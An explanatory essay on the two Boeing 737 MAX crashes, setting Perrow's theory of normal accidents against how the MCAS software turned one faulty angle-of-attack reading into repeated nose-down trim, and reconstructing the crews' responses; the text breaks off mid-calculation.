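# The Boeing 737 MAX crashes and hidden automation authority

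## The crashes, the aircraft's controls and the idea of a system accident

The Boeing 737 MAX is the newest generation of a twin-engine airliner that Boeing first built in the 1960s. Two crashed within five months. On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off from Jakarta (Molloy 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 came down near Ejere, shortly after leaving Addis Ababa for Nairobi, killing all 157 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations because the aircraft was an American design. According to its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a sensor gave a false reading on both flights, and a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), responded by repeatedly pushing the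 nose down. Before the first crash Boeing had not explained MCAS to the pilots who flew the aircraft. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash, and the grounding lasted 20 months, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24.

### How the tail controls the nose

A wing produces lift by meeting the oncoming air at a slight upward tilt, called the angle of attack. This differs from the angle of the nose to the horizon. A sinking aircraft can have its nose level and still have a high angle of attack, because the air meets the wing from below. Up to a point, a larger angle of attack gives more lift. Past that point the air breaks away from the wing's curved upper surface, lift drops, and the aircraft starts to fall. Pilots call this a stall, and it has nothing to do with the engines stopping. They recover by lowering the nose to reduce the angle of attack. The aircraft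 loses height as they do this, which is why a stall just after take-off is so dangerous.

Pilots cannot judge the angle of attack by looking out of the window, so the 737 has a small vane on each side of its nose that lines up with the passing air. Computers read the vane's position, and when the reading comes close to the stalling angle, a motor called the stick shaker rattles the pilot's control column. The stick shaker is only a warning and moves nothing on the wings or tail. On both accident flights, the captain's stick shaker gave a false warning around lift-off because the left-hand sensor read far too high.

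The pilot raises and lowers the nose with the tail, a small horizontal wing in two parts. The larger, front part is the stabilizer. The elevators are hinged flaps along its rear edge that the pilot moves by pulling or pushing the column. When the pilot pulls, the elevators tilt up, the air pushes the tail down, and the nose rises.

An airliner's balance shifts during a flight as the aircraft burns fuel, gains speed and retracts its flaps (panels that give the wing extra lift at low speed). Each change leaves the pilot holding a steady push or pull on the column. To remove that force, the pilot trims the aircraft by changing the angle of the whole stabilizer, which on the 737 pivots up and down as an electric motor turns a long screw. An aircraft in trim holds its attitude with no force on the column. Thumb switches on the control wheel run the motor. Two cutout switches on the stand between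 the pilots disconnect it, and the crew then has to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

A badly set stabilizer can overpower the elevators. Textbooks approximate the lift of such a tail as proportional to

V² × (i + τe)

where V is the airspeed, i the angle at which the stabilizer meets the air, e the angle of the elevator, and τ a number smaller than one, because the elevator is only the rear strip of the surface. If τ is, say, one half, the pilot needs two degrees of elevator to cancel each degree of wrong stabilizer. The elevator can swing only so far. Beyond a certain stabilizer setting, then, pulling the column all the way back no longer brings the nose up.

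A pilot may well run out of strength before that, since the column gets heavier as the aircraft speeds up, and an aircraft with its nose down speeds up. Fortune (2018) reported that the Lion Air pilots were pulling with as much as 100 pounds (45 kg) of force. In ordinary flying, a pilot who feels the column grow heavy runs the trim motor for a few seconds and the load goes away. On the two MAX flights, MCAS kept running the same motor in the opposite direction.

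### Perrow's normal accidents

The idea of a system accident comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalls that in 1979 he took on a position paper about the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The work grew into his book *Normal Accidents* (1984, second edition 1999). He starts from the fact that everything in an industrial system fails now and then, including the equipment, the operators and the design, so engineers add backups and alarms. Perrow was interested in the rare cases where two or more small failures, each of which the backups could have absorbed, combine in a way that nobody had planned for. He argued that some systems are built so that this is bound to happen eventually, and he called such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, not because they are frequent.

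Perrow uses the term "interactive complexity" for the property of a system that lets failures combine unexpectedly. In a linear interaction, one part affects the next in an expected sequence, or at least visibly. For example, a crane operator who sees a load slipping above a boiler knows what is about to happen. In a complex interaction, parts affect each other in ways that operators do not expect and often cannot see or cannot understand in time. Crowded parts and gauges that measure things only indirectly make such interactions more likely. Perrow says linear interactions predominate in every system, so complexity is a matter of degree. He also counts some deliberately designed links as complex, if they come into play so rarely that people forget them.

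Tight coupling is a lack of slack. Steps follow one another fast and in a fixed order, nobody can halt the process to think, and the only backups are those the designers provided beforehand. A university is loosely coupled, since a dean can find a substitute for a sick lecturer or reverse a bad decision next term. An airliner two minutes after take-off is very tightly coupled. A strange combination of faults is not enough for a normal accident if people have time to sort it out. Encyclopedia.com's article *Normal Accidents* makes this point with the example of two faults that start a fire and also silence the fire alarm.

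Three Mile Island had both properties. According to Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the accident in March 1979 probably began when a faulty check valve let water into a part of the plant where it did not belong. A relief valve then stuck open, and the reactor began to lose its cooling water. An indicator in the control room showed the relief valve as closed because it registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators saw pressure rising in the pressurizer, the vessel that regulates pressure in the reactor, while it fell in the core. They had no gauge for the water level in the core. Fearing that the pressurizer would fill completely, which can damage the plant, they cut back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do, and over half of the core melted.

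In his later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Only part of the core melted, because someone who had just arrived, about two hours into the accident, understood what was happening.

### Where aircraft fall on the chart

Perrow charted whole industries by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled.

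| | Mostly linear interactions | Many complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities |

Perrow grouped aircraft with nuclear plants, among the technologies where he expected system accidents. He treated the air traffic system separately and thought it had become safer by loosening its coupling, for instance through rules that keep aircraft well apart. He was fairly relaxed about flying in general. He called it safer than being at home and expected growing traffic to bring crashes that were mostly preventable, though some would be "inherent in the system".

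The chart has drawn much criticism. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that airliners have a remarkably low accident rate despite being in the chart's dangerous corner. They add that mining and oil refining, which Perrow rated as less prone to system accidents or grouped with manufacturing, have killed many people. I would not give too much weight to accident rates here, since Perrow always said that system accidents were rare.

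Their other, stronger objection is that Perrow rates all the designs in an industry alike, although engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled each design will be. Leveson and colleagues note that spacecraft designers, for example, prefer conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred some positions on the chart from a rough idea of how often system accidents happened, which would make the reasoning circular. So the position of "aircraft" on the chart cannot establish what kind of accident one model had through one software function. Establishing that requires examining the design and the people who approved it.

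### Which kind of accident

Perrow distinguishes system accidents from component-failure accidents, which he thought were far more common. In a component-failure accident, one or more parts fail and the damage follows in an expected sequence, as when a dam gives way and floods the valley below. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that designers and operators did not anticipate. In *Accidents, Normal*, he found that the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Bhopal gas leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes in every case.

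Perrow combines two tests that can give different answers. The first is whether the designers anticipated the interaction, and Psych Safety's summary, *Normal Accidents*, reduces the whole distinction to this. The second is whether people were careful. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow describes a normal accident as one where everyone tries very hard to play safe, and he excludes the Fukushima nuclear disaster because the utility ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. The tests conflict when designers miss an interaction because they never looked for it, although a reasonable search would have found it. The accident fits the first test because they did not anticipate the interaction, but it fails the second because people who skip a reasonable search are hardly trying very hard.

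Even the Three Mile Island accident was preceded by warnings. The same kind of relief valve had failed at least 11 times at other plants. In 1977 operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the cooling water in much the same situation, and an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote a memo urging the company to warn its customers. The memo circulated inside the company, which sent it out only after Three Mile Island, 19 months after he wrote it. Perrow knew all this and still called the accident unforeseeable. He argued that the industry received too many warnings (utilities sent the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year) for anyone to pick out the one that mattered except in hindsight. His argument has some merit, but it is hard to call an accident unforeseeable when engineers had described its central mistake in writing.

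The choice of label also affects who gets blamed. Perrow expected companies to resist the word "normal", since using it means admitting that the plant will have another accident. Babcock & Wilcox did resist it, and blamed one stuck valve and the operators. After an air crash, a manufacturer might instead favor the label, because it could then argue that it was not at fault for failing to check for an interaction that nobody could have foreseen.

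Counting the causes in the official reports does not settle whether the two MAX crashes were system accidents, because an investigator can divide almost any accident into more factors or fewer. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610, as Molloy reports, which looks like Perrow's chain of small failures. Ethiopian investigators named only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause of flight 302, according to Flightradar24, and their American and French counterparts unusually published separate comments. Apart from the sensor, it is not obvious which component failed. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that accidents can also happen when parts work as intended but interact unsafely, and software that acts on a false reading fits that description.

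The crews were also confused. Perrow treats an operator's confusion as a sign that the system is complex, but pilots may be confused because nobody has told them what the aircraft can do. The question about the 737 MAX is therefore whether the system was too complex for anyone to foresee its failure, or whether people failed to check and disclose a hazard they could have foreseen. The answer depends on what Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certified the aircraft, knew about MCAS, what ordinary checks would have shown them, and what they told pilots.

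## How MCAS turned a sensor reading into a nose-down command

The need for MCAS arose from where Boeing mounted the 737 MAX's engines. By 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft to compete, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing decided instead to put larger, more fuel-efficient engines on the existing 737. The 737 sits unusually low because Boeing designed it when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage in by hand. The engines of the previous generation, the 737 Next Generation (NG), cleared the ground by only 17 inches (43 cm), compared with 28 inches on Boeing's 787. The larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher.

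The move changed how the aircraft behaved at high angles of attack. The casing around an engine produces some lift when air meets it from below. On the MAX this lift acts further ahead of the aircraft's center of gravity, so it tips the nose up, and it grows with the angle of attack. The NTSB reports that Boeing found the effect during preliminary design, at high angles of attack and middling Mach numbers (the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The House committee attributes the pitch-up to the pilots adding thrust, but engines slung under the wing have that effect on every 737. The NTSB's explanation, based on the new engine and its casing, accounts better for what had changed.

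### Making the column heavier

The problem appeared in a certification test called a wind-up turn, in which the pilot banks the aircraft at high speed and keeps tightening the turn, increasing the load on the wings. In a level turn at bank angle φ, the wings carry 1/cos φ times the aircraft's weight, or twice its weight (2 g) at 60 degrees. The pilot tightens the turn by pulling on the column, and US rules require a smooth transition as the aircraft nears its limit. On the MAX, pilots felt the column's resistance decrease as they pulled, which makes it easy to pull too far when the aircraft is close to a stall.

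Boeing first tried vortex generators, small metal vanes that stir up the air flowing over the wing. They did not solve the problem, so Boeing turned to software. If the stabilizer moves toward nose-down during the turn, the pilot has to pull harder to hold the same turn, and the column no longer feels light. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air 610, MCAS was meant to provide "a desirable increase in stick force gradient" and to reduce the pitch-up. The gradient is how much harder the pilot must pull for each increase in g. This was an unusual use of the stabilizer, which normally takes force off the column.

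Boeing has always denied that MCAS was an anti-stall system, saying it made the MAX handle like the NG so that airlines could use the same pilots on both with little extra training. *The Skill Assumption*, a paper by Van Paassen, Reitsma and colleagues from Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO, describes MCAS as intended to keep the aircraft from stalling. The two descriptions overlap, since a heavier control column near a stall discourages pilots from flying that close to one.

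It is unclear whether the MAX needed MCAS at all. In November 2019 Jim Marko, a manager at the Canadian regulator, Transport Canada, suggested that his foreign counterparts consider the safety benefits of removing it. In 2020, after the crashes, the FAA, Transport Canada and the European regulator evaluated flight tests with MCAS switched off and suggested that the aircraft might have met the certification standards without it. However, Boeing's pilots had found that the column force fell short of what the rule required, and competent test pilots may well differ on how smooth is smooth enough. The regulators also left MCAS in the repaired aircraft. But the MAX did not depend on MCAS to stay in the air, and even by Boeing's account, the system's original function was for flight conditions that airliners hardly ever enter in service.

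### The algorithm

MCAS was software in the 737 MAX's two flight control computers. It was part of an older function, speed trim, which moves the stabilizer in manual flight to help hold the speed the pilots have set. Only one computer, the master, ran MCAS on a given flight. The left computer was the master when the aircraft powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. Each computer read the angle of attack from the vane on its own side, so MCAS used only one vane at a time.

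KNKT describes the logic of the version that Boeing delivered to airlines:

1. MCAS became active when the aircraft was flying with the autopilot off and the flaps up, and the angle of attack reading rose above a threshold. The threshold varied with the Mach number.
2. The computer then ran the trim motor nose-down at a high rate. It set the size of the movement from the angle of attack and the Mach number, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees at low Mach numbers and 0.65 degrees at high ones.
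3. When the reading fell below a reset threshold, the computer moved the stabilizer back to where it had started, and MCAS was ready to act again.
4. If the pilot pressed the thumb switches, the movement stopped or reversed. Five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS reset. If the reading was still too high, the computer issued a new command, sized afresh.

The flight recorder on Lion Air 610 showed one eight-second MCAS command moving the stabilizer from 5.4 to 3.4 units on the cockpit scale, where a unit is one degree. At that rate, a quarter of a degree per second, a full movement of 2.5 degrees would take ten seconds. This fits the NTSB's readings, in which the first command lasted ten seconds on Lion Air 610 and nine on Ethiopian 302. The thumb switches run the motor at its low rate when the flaps are up, so a pilot probably needed longer to undo a movement than MCAS took to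 make it.

With a correct reading, the first three steps correct themselves. The nose comes down, the angle of attack falls, the reading falls with it, and the stabilizer returns. A false reading breaks this loop. Suppose the vane reads *b* degrees too high and the reset threshold is *T*. If the true angle is α, the computer receives α + *b*, and the return in step 3 happens only when

α < T − b

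The two vanes on Lion Air 610 differed by about 21 degrees. If *T* had been 10 degrees, for example, the true angle of attack would have had to fall to minus 11 degrees before MCAS moved the stabilizer back. At that angle, the wings would be pushing the aircraft hard toward the ground. In practice, MCAS never moved the stabilizer back.

The aircraft's computers checked the angle-of-attack vane's electrical circuits and would have discarded its signal if they had found a fault, but a vane with sound circuits can still be wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS also had no effective test of whether an angle was physically plausible. On Ethiopian 302, the left vane's reading jumped shortly after lift-off to 74.5 degrees, an angle at which no airliner climbs, and MCAS acted on it as soon as the other conditions were met.

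### The redesign of March 2016

The first version of MCAS acted only at higher speeds and needed two triggers, a high angle of attack and a high g-force. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX also handled poorly near the stall at low speed. An aircraft that slows gradually toward a stall in straight flight experiences only about 1 g, so the g trigger would have kept MCAS from activating in the case Boeing now wanted it to cover. Boeing dropped that trigger and raised the limit on stabilizer movement. Leaders of the MAX program approved the redesign on 30 March 2016, a year before certification, but some of the certification documents were never updated to reflect it.

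The Indonesian (KNKT) and congressional reports both give the stabilizer movement limit as 0.6 degrees for the old version of MCAS and 2.5 degrees for the new one, which supports the frequent press claim that the new version moved the stabilizer four times as far. But KNKT adds that the 2.5-degree limit applied at low Mach numbers. At high Mach numbers, the limit was 0.65 degrees, barely more than before.

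The larger movement at low speed was sensible because the force on the tail grows with the square of the airspeed. At half the speed, the stabilizer has to move four times as far to have the same effect, and the ratio of 2.5 to 0.65 is close to four. The larger movement therefore gave MCAS roughly the same strength at low speed as it already had at high speed. But the aircraft then gains speed, and a 40 percent gain roughly doubles the force from the same stabilizer setting.

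Removing the g trigger probably mattered more, because it was a second condition that a faulty vane could not satisfy. The load on an aircraft is close to 1 g in a normal climb after take-off, so a false angle of attack would most likely not have activated the first version of MCAS. Boeing presumably included the g trigger only to confine MCAS to tight turns, but it would also have protected against a bad sensor. After the redesign, a single faulty vane could activate MCAS.

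### What stopped MCAS and what did not

Pilots had several ways to stop MCAS, but the most natural one did not work.

| Pilot's action | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pressing the thumb switches | The movement stopped or reversed, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming |
| Setting either cutout switch to CUTOUT | The trim motor lost power, which ended MCAS but also disabled the thumb switches |
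| Extending the flaps | MCAS stayed inactive until the flaps were up again |
| Engaging the autopilot | MCAS became inactive, but the autopilot would not engage unless the pilot's force on the controls was very light |
| Pulling the column | The nose-down movement continued |

Pilots pull back on the control column when the nose drops, and on earlier 737s this also stopped the trim. Switches linked to the columns cut off any trim command that opposed the pilot's input, so the stabilizer could not move nose-down while the pilot pulled back. MCAS could not work with this protection in place, because pilots pull back throughout a wind-up turn. Boeing therefore modified the switching unit on the first officer's column so that pulling back had no effect on the trim while MCAS was active. The protection returned whenever MCAS finished a movement, which must have made the system's behavior even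 harder to understand.

Boeing also changed the cutout switches. On earlier 737s, pilots could turn off the automatic trim and still trim with the thumb switches. On the MAX, either cutout switch disabled both, leaving pilots only the hand wheel to correct any trim MCAS had already applied.

Boeing relied on an existing checklist, Runaway Stabilizer, in which the crew uses the cutout switches to deal with a misbehaving stabilizer. The checklist applies when uncommanded trim movement "occurs continuously". Van Paassen and colleagues argue that, strictly speaking, MCAS did not meet this condition, because it moved the stabilizer in bursts and trimmed in the opposite direction after the pilot had trimmed. In a classic runaway, a switch or relay sticks and the stabilizer keeps moving steadily in the direction the pilot had chosen. The trim wheels beside the pilots also turn on their own in normal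 flight, because speed trim can run for several seconds at a time. One of the paper's co-authors, an airline pilot, has found that speed trim can move the stabilizer against what the pilot wants.

The checklist works if the crew uses it, and the crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight did stop MCAS with the cutout switches. But a pilot has to recognize the trigger first, and the checklist described a different pattern from the one MCAS produced.

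### The tanker's version

Boeing had already put a function called MCAS on the KC-46, a US Air Force refueling tanker derived from the 767 airliner, because moving and unloading fuel shifts the tanker's balance. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the KC-46 version differs from the MAX's in four ways. It takes readings from at least two angle of attack sensors, moves the stabilizer only once per activation, and has limited power to push the nose down. The pilot can also switch it off by pulling back on the stick.

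Boeing could have copied the tanker's safeguards onto the MAX, except the one that made the system give way when the pilot pulled on the column. The MAX function had to add weight to the column while the pilot was pulling, which it could not do if it gave way at the first pull. The other safeguards were feasible because the MAX already had a second vane to compare with the first, and a wind-up turn does not require the stabilizer to move repeatedly. After the crashes, Boeing made the MAX compare both vanes, limited MCAS to one movement for each high reading, and let pilots counter it with the column.

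### How few movements it took

Each MCAS command could move the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees, but nothing limited the total. The MAX's stabilizer can travel 17.1 degrees, and the cockpit scale shows 0 at the nose-down end. Crews set the stabilizer before take-off according to the aircraft's center of gravity, and about 5 units is an ordinary setting. Lion Air 610's stabilizer was at 5.4 units when the captain handed control to the first officer.

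If the stabilizer starts at 5.4 units, one full MCAS movement brings it to 2.9 units and a second to 0.4. A third reaches the end of the travel in under two seconds. At a quarter of a degree per second, with a five-second wait after each reset, the sequence takes a little over half a minute. With the 0.6-degree movements of the first version of MCAS, it would have taken nine movements.

MCAS had to reset between these movements. With a reading stuck high, the reset came from the pilot's thumb switches. According to KNKT's description, a pilot who never touched them would have faced only one movement of up to 2.5 degrees. Trimming briefly and letting go would have brought another full movement five seconds later, so a small correction could leave the aircraft worse off than no correction.

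If MCAS moves the stabilizer down by *m* each time and the pilot trims back by *c*, then after *n* rounds a stabilizer that started at *s* stands at

s − n(m − c)

On Lion Air 610, MCAS moved the stabilizer 2.0 units nose-down, and the first officer corrected by 0.2. That left a net change of 1.8 units, and three such cycles would use up all 5.4 available units. A pilot who corrects fully each time prevents any net change, but MCAS repeats the command for as long as the sensor reading stays high. The NTSB counted more than 20 nose-down commands in about the last six minutes of the flight, and the crew fully countered nearly all of them.

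The crew would lose control well before the stabilizer reached its limit. With τ at one half, as before, they would need ten more degrees of elevator to offset just the first two full stabilizer movements.

During flight testing on 13 June 2016, less than three months after the redesign, a Boeing test pilot flying a low-speed maneuver found MCAS working against his attempts to trim. An engineer who reviewed the data noted the function's "ratchiness" and recommended that Boeing examine it through its defect-tracking system. Days later, an engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. On 20 June, 28 months before Lion Air 610 crashed, a colleague wrote that they did not think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up "in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far from its balanced setting.

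## What one false reading did on three flights, and how long the crews had

Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302 both ended in the "large mistrim" that a Boeing employee had described in June 2016. The Lion Air aircraft had come close to one on a flight the evening before it crashed, but landed safely. On all three flights the left-hand angle-of-attack vane read far too high, although the fault was different on each aircraft.

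### Two bad sensors

The Lion Air aircraft was less than three months old. In late October 2018 the speed and altitude readings repeatedly vanished from the captain's display, and amber flags appeared in their place. Each vane sends its angle to an air data computer, which uses it to work out speed and altitude. When the computer finds an electrical fault, the display shows a flag instead of a wrong number, which is the safer way for a sensor to fail. On 28 October an engineer at Denpasar, in Bali, replaced the vane.

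The replacement was a second-hand vane that Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair shop, had overhauled in 2017 and left miscalibrated by about 21 degrees. The aircraft could detect the fault in the vane the engineer had removed, but not the miscalibration, because the replacement's circuits worked.

After fitting a vane, an engineer has to move it to known positions and check the angle the computers receive. This test should reveal a 21-degree error at once, but KNKT could not establish that the engineer had done it properly. According to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*, the investigators also found 31 pages missing from the October maintenance logs and thought Lion Air should have grounded the jet after the faults on earlier flights.

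The left vane on Ethiopian 302 worked normally during the take-off run. Just after lift-off its reading dipped to 11.1 degrees, rose to 35.7 and then reached 74.5 within three-quarters of a second, while the right vane's reading never went above 15.3. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the fullest account of what followed.

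The Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault, citing earlier problems that had begun 18 days after Boeing delivered the aircraft. In December 2018 pilots reported erratic altitude and vertical speed readings, and an unwanted roll under autopilot. In the ten days before the crash, the captain's power socket went dead and the small generator in the tail failed to start. The investigators pointed out that a bird could not have caused any of these problems. They searched the runway and its edges on foot and found no bird or any piece of the vane. They criticized Collins Aerospace, which made the vane, for running laboratory tests without examining how Boeing had installed and tested the wiring.

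The NTSB concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the vane, and it complained that the Ethiopian bureau had left the evidence for this out of its report (NTSB, 2023). The flight recorder data favor the NTSB's explanation over a wiring fault. A caution light for the heater that keeps ice off the vane came on four seconds after the reading went wrong. The circuit that detects a failed heater takes three to five seconds to react, so the heater and the reading must have failed at almost the same moment. The vane's shaft also turns two angle detectors, one for the stall warning and one for the air data computer. Both went wrong together, and the computers that monitor their circuits reported no fault in either. If something broke the vane off its shaft, that would explain all of these failures. A wiring fault would have had to disable the heater and push two independent signals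 to false but believable values. The earlier problems did not involve the vane.

Finding nothing on the runway is weak evidence against a bird strike. The search started near taxiway C and extended toward taxiways D and B, and the aircraft was over taxiway D when the left reading first went wrong. Anything that broke off at more than 100 knots would probably have landed beyond that point.

### Why the crews could not see a single cause

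The angle-of-attack display was an optional extra that neither aircraft had, so the crews saw only the bad vane's effects on other systems.

| Where the false angle went | What the crew saw or felt |
|---|---|
| Stall warning computer | The captain's stick shaker ran, and his display marked a safe speed as dangerously slow |
| Air data computer | The captain's speed and altitude fell below the first officer's, and alerts reported that the two sides disagreed |
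| Elevator feel system | The column became heavier, and a light could warn of a difference in hydraulic pressure |
| Flight control computer | The nose went down by itself once the flaps were up |

The second row is the least obvious. An aircraft measures its altitude and speed partly from the air pressure at small holes in its skin, and that pressure changes with the angle of the airflow. Each air data computer corrects for this using the vane on its own side. A false angle therefore leads to wrong altitude and speed readings, even though the pressure sensors are working.

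The elevator feel shift, listed in the third row, made the crew's work physically harder. As a 737 nears a stall, this device roughly doubles the force on the column, which discourages the pilot from pulling back further. It has no cockpit light of its own. A false stall reading can trigger it in normal flight, so it may well have been adding to the load on the column before MCAS activated.

None of the alerts identified the vane as the source of the false reading. Boeing's design included an alert that compares the two vanes, but it did not work on either aircraft. The crews got separate warnings about speed, altitude and stalling, each with its own checklist. The NTSB explains that in highly integrated aircraft every connected system registers the same failure separately, and cites research showing that competing alerts narrow people's attention and delay their response.

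Some of the warnings also called for opposite actions. On Ethiopian 302, the stick shaker signaled the crew to lower the nose while a ground-proximity warning signaled them to pull up. Later, a clacker sounded because the aircraft was too fast, while the captain's speed display, corrupted by the false vane reading, still showed the speed as dangerously low.

### The flight that landed

The first crew to encounter MCAS took off from Denpasar for Jakarta on the evening of 28 October. The stick shaker started as the nose came up and continued for the entire flight. The captain compared his instruments with the standby set, decided that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer, whose speed and altitude readings were correct.

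When the flaps came up, MCAS ran the trim nose-down for ten seconds. The first officer trimmed back, and MCAS did it again. After several rounds the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them work out what to do. The captain set the cutout switches to CUTOUT, then returned them to NORMAL, and the problem came back almost immediately. He set the switches to CUTOUT again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

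The crew took roughly three to four minutes after the first MCAS command to reach for the switches. They had two advantages over the later crews. A third pilot could watch while the other two flew and talked on the radio. They had also trimmed back after each MCAS movement, so the stabilizer was reasonably close to balance when the motor lost power, which made the hand wheel usable.

The crew completed three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. None included an instruction to land at the nearest airport, and the crew flew on to Jakarta for more than an hour.

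Afterwards, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and the light for the elevator feel system, but he did not record the continuous stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches in the log. The bad vane had caused all three of the problems he reported, but engineers in Jakarta treated them as separate faults. They flushed the captain's air pressure modules and cleaned an electrical connector on the elevator feel computer, and both systems passed ground tests. Those tests would not have revealed much, because the speed and altitude errors appear only with air moving past the aircraft. KNKT's final report names the incomplete log entry among the factors in the accident, since neither the engineers nor the next crew knew that the previous pilots had needed to disconnect the trim.

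### Lion Air 610

The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. The stick shaker started at the same point. The first officer asked a controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed on radar, so the crew evidently knew their instruments disagreed but not which to believe.

The flight then went through four stages:

1. The flaps came up, and MCAS ran the trim nose-down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed back. Five seconds after they stopped, MCAS acted again, and they trimmed back again.
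2. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive.
3. They retracted the flaps fully, and MCAS resumed. Over the next six minutes it acted more than 20 times, about once every 17 seconds, and the captain countered it each time.
4. The captain gave control to the first officer, who trimmed back only briefly. The last few commands therefore added up, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

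In the second stage, the crew retracted the flaps, not knowing that extending them was one of the few ways to stop MCAS. Nothing in the cockpit indicated that the flaps affected the trim, so a crew that had never heard of MCAS could not have known that the aircraft was easier to control because the flaps were out.

In the third stage the captain was using the thumb switches as the designers had expected, which worked for six minutes but took up much of his attention. The first officer spent several minutes searching the handbook for the checklist on unreliable airspeed, which would not have stopped MCAS. Nobody was free to watch the trim wheel and ask why it kept turning. The captain does not seem to have told the first officer how much he had been trimming, which was what the first officer most needed to know.

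KNKT criticized the design, but it also found that the crew had managed the workload poorly and had shown the same weaknesses in earlier training. Euronews (2019) summed up the causes in the Indonesian findings as a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

### Ethiopian 302

By March 2019 pilots knew that MCAS existed, and an FAA directive of November 2018 had told them to use the cutout switches if a false reading set it off. The Ethiopian crew used the switches faster than the surviving Lion Air crew had.

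The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. The captain was flying from the left seat, the side with the bad vane. Times in the table below are in minutes and seconds from when the left reading went wrong, just after lift-off. The last column gives the stabilizer's position on the cockpit scale, where a lower number is further nose-down.

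| Time | What happened | Stabilizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Left vane goes wrong; captain's stick shaker starts | 5.6 |
| 0:04 | Caution light for the vane heater comes on | 5.6 |
| 0:12 and 0:17 | Captain twice tries to engage the autopilot, which refuses | 5.6 |
| 0:39 | Third attempt succeeds, about 1,000 feet (300 m) up | 5.6 |
| 1:01 | Captain orders the flaps up | 4.6 |
| 1:12 | Autopilot disconnects itself | 4.6 |
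| 1:16 | MCAS acts for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 1:30 | Captain trims nose-up for about two seconds | 2.3 |
| 1:38 | MCAS acts again | about 0.5 |
| 1:44 | Captain trims nose-up for nine seconds, cutting MCAS short | 2.3 |
| 1:54 | Crew sets the cutout switches to CUTOUT | 2.3 |
| 1:59 | Third MCAS command; the motor has no power | 2.3 |
| 2:37 | Speed passes 340 knots, the maximum; the clacker starts | 2.3 |
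| 3:03 to 3:12 | First officer tries the hand wheel and reports that it is not working | 2.3 |
| 3:28 | Captain asks to return to the airport | 2.3 |
| 4:03 | Crew checks the caution light; captain reads out "Left Alpha Vane" | 2.3 |
| 4:27 | Electric trim is on again; captain trims nose-up in two short bursts | 2.3 |
| 4:37 | MCAS acts for five seconds | 1.0 |
| 5:00 | Both recorders stop | |

The false angle reading started to push the aircraft down before MCAS acted. The aircraft was flying slower than the minimum safe speed the autopilot had computed from the left vane, so the autopilot lowered the nose to gain speed and moved the stabilizer one unit nose-down. The aircraft climbed to about 1,450 feet above the runway, then started to sink at 1,400 feet a minute. The autopilot disconnected because it could not hold the climb. Four seconds later, the flaps reached the up position and MCAS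 activated.

By the end of the first MCAS command, the captain was pulling with about 90 pounds (41 kg) of force. His two seconds of trim reversed only 0.2 of the 2.5 units that MCAS had moved the stabilizer. After the second command, he trimmed for longer and reversed that movement, but not the first. The first officer had twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. This was the correct action, but the stabilizer was still 2.3 units below its position before MCAS first acted, and the crew had just cut off the motor that could move it back.

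The captain's nine-second correction had moved the trim about 0.2 units a second. At that rate, another 11 or 12 seconds on the thumb switches would have made up the difference. The surviving Lion Air crew had trimmed first and then cut the power.

### The hand wheel and the speed

The trim wheel moves the stabilizer through cables and needs about 15 turns per unit, so recovering 2.3 units would have taken about 35 turns. The first officer tried for less than ten seconds before reporting that it was not working, probably because he could not turn it.

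Two loads on the stabilizer make the wheel stiff. One comes from speed, since air loads grow with the square of the airspeed. The right-hand instruments showed 267 knots when MCAS first acted and 367 knots just before the crew restored the power, which gives

(367 / 267)² ≈ 1.9

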